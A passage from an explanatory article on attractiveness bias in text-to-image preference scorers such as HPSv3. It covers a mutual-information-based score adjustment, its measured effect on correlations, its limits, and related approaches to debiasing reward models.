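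$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose the two constants to minimise

$$\lVert S - \hat S \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S)$$

The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The team fitted the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on 9,000 more. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correlation also shrank for every other combination of generator and scorer they tried, though some were still as high as 0.11.

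If scores and attractiveness follow bell curves, these correlations give rough estimates of how often the labels favor the more attractive face. With two candidates per prompt, HPSv3 would score that face higher about 61% of the time before the adjustment and 53% after. When a team pairs the highest-scoring of 16 candidates with the lowest-scoring, the rates are about 80% and 59%, so even the small remaining correlation noticeably tilts the labels toward attractive faces.

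The adjustment can also remove useful information. Misshapen eyes make a face less attractive and also make the picture worse, and the formula doesn't separate the two effects. The team wants attractiveness to count only when the prompt specifies it, so a full system would also have to detect those prompts.

Other teams change the scorer or how they use it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes training a scorer on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation, so that it relies less on these features. Lim and Gandelsman suggest first having a vision-language model check whether images match the prompt, then using HPSv3 only to judge their looks, but didn't test this.

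Mannering and colleagues tested only the adjusted scores and didn't tune a generator with them, so they haven't shown that a lower correlation produces a less biased generator. Youth and other traits associated with attractiveness could still earn higher scores and bring back part of the bias.

The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning and concerns visual flaws. Hong and colleagues built a scorer that penalises such flaws and added it to HPS as a reward for Janus-Pro. Compared with HPS alone, the combined reward raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. Changing the reward can therefore change what the generator produces. A direct test for attractiveness would label the same candidates once with the original scores and once with the adjusted scores, tune a generator on each set of labels, and compare the faces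 the two generators produce from neutral prompts.
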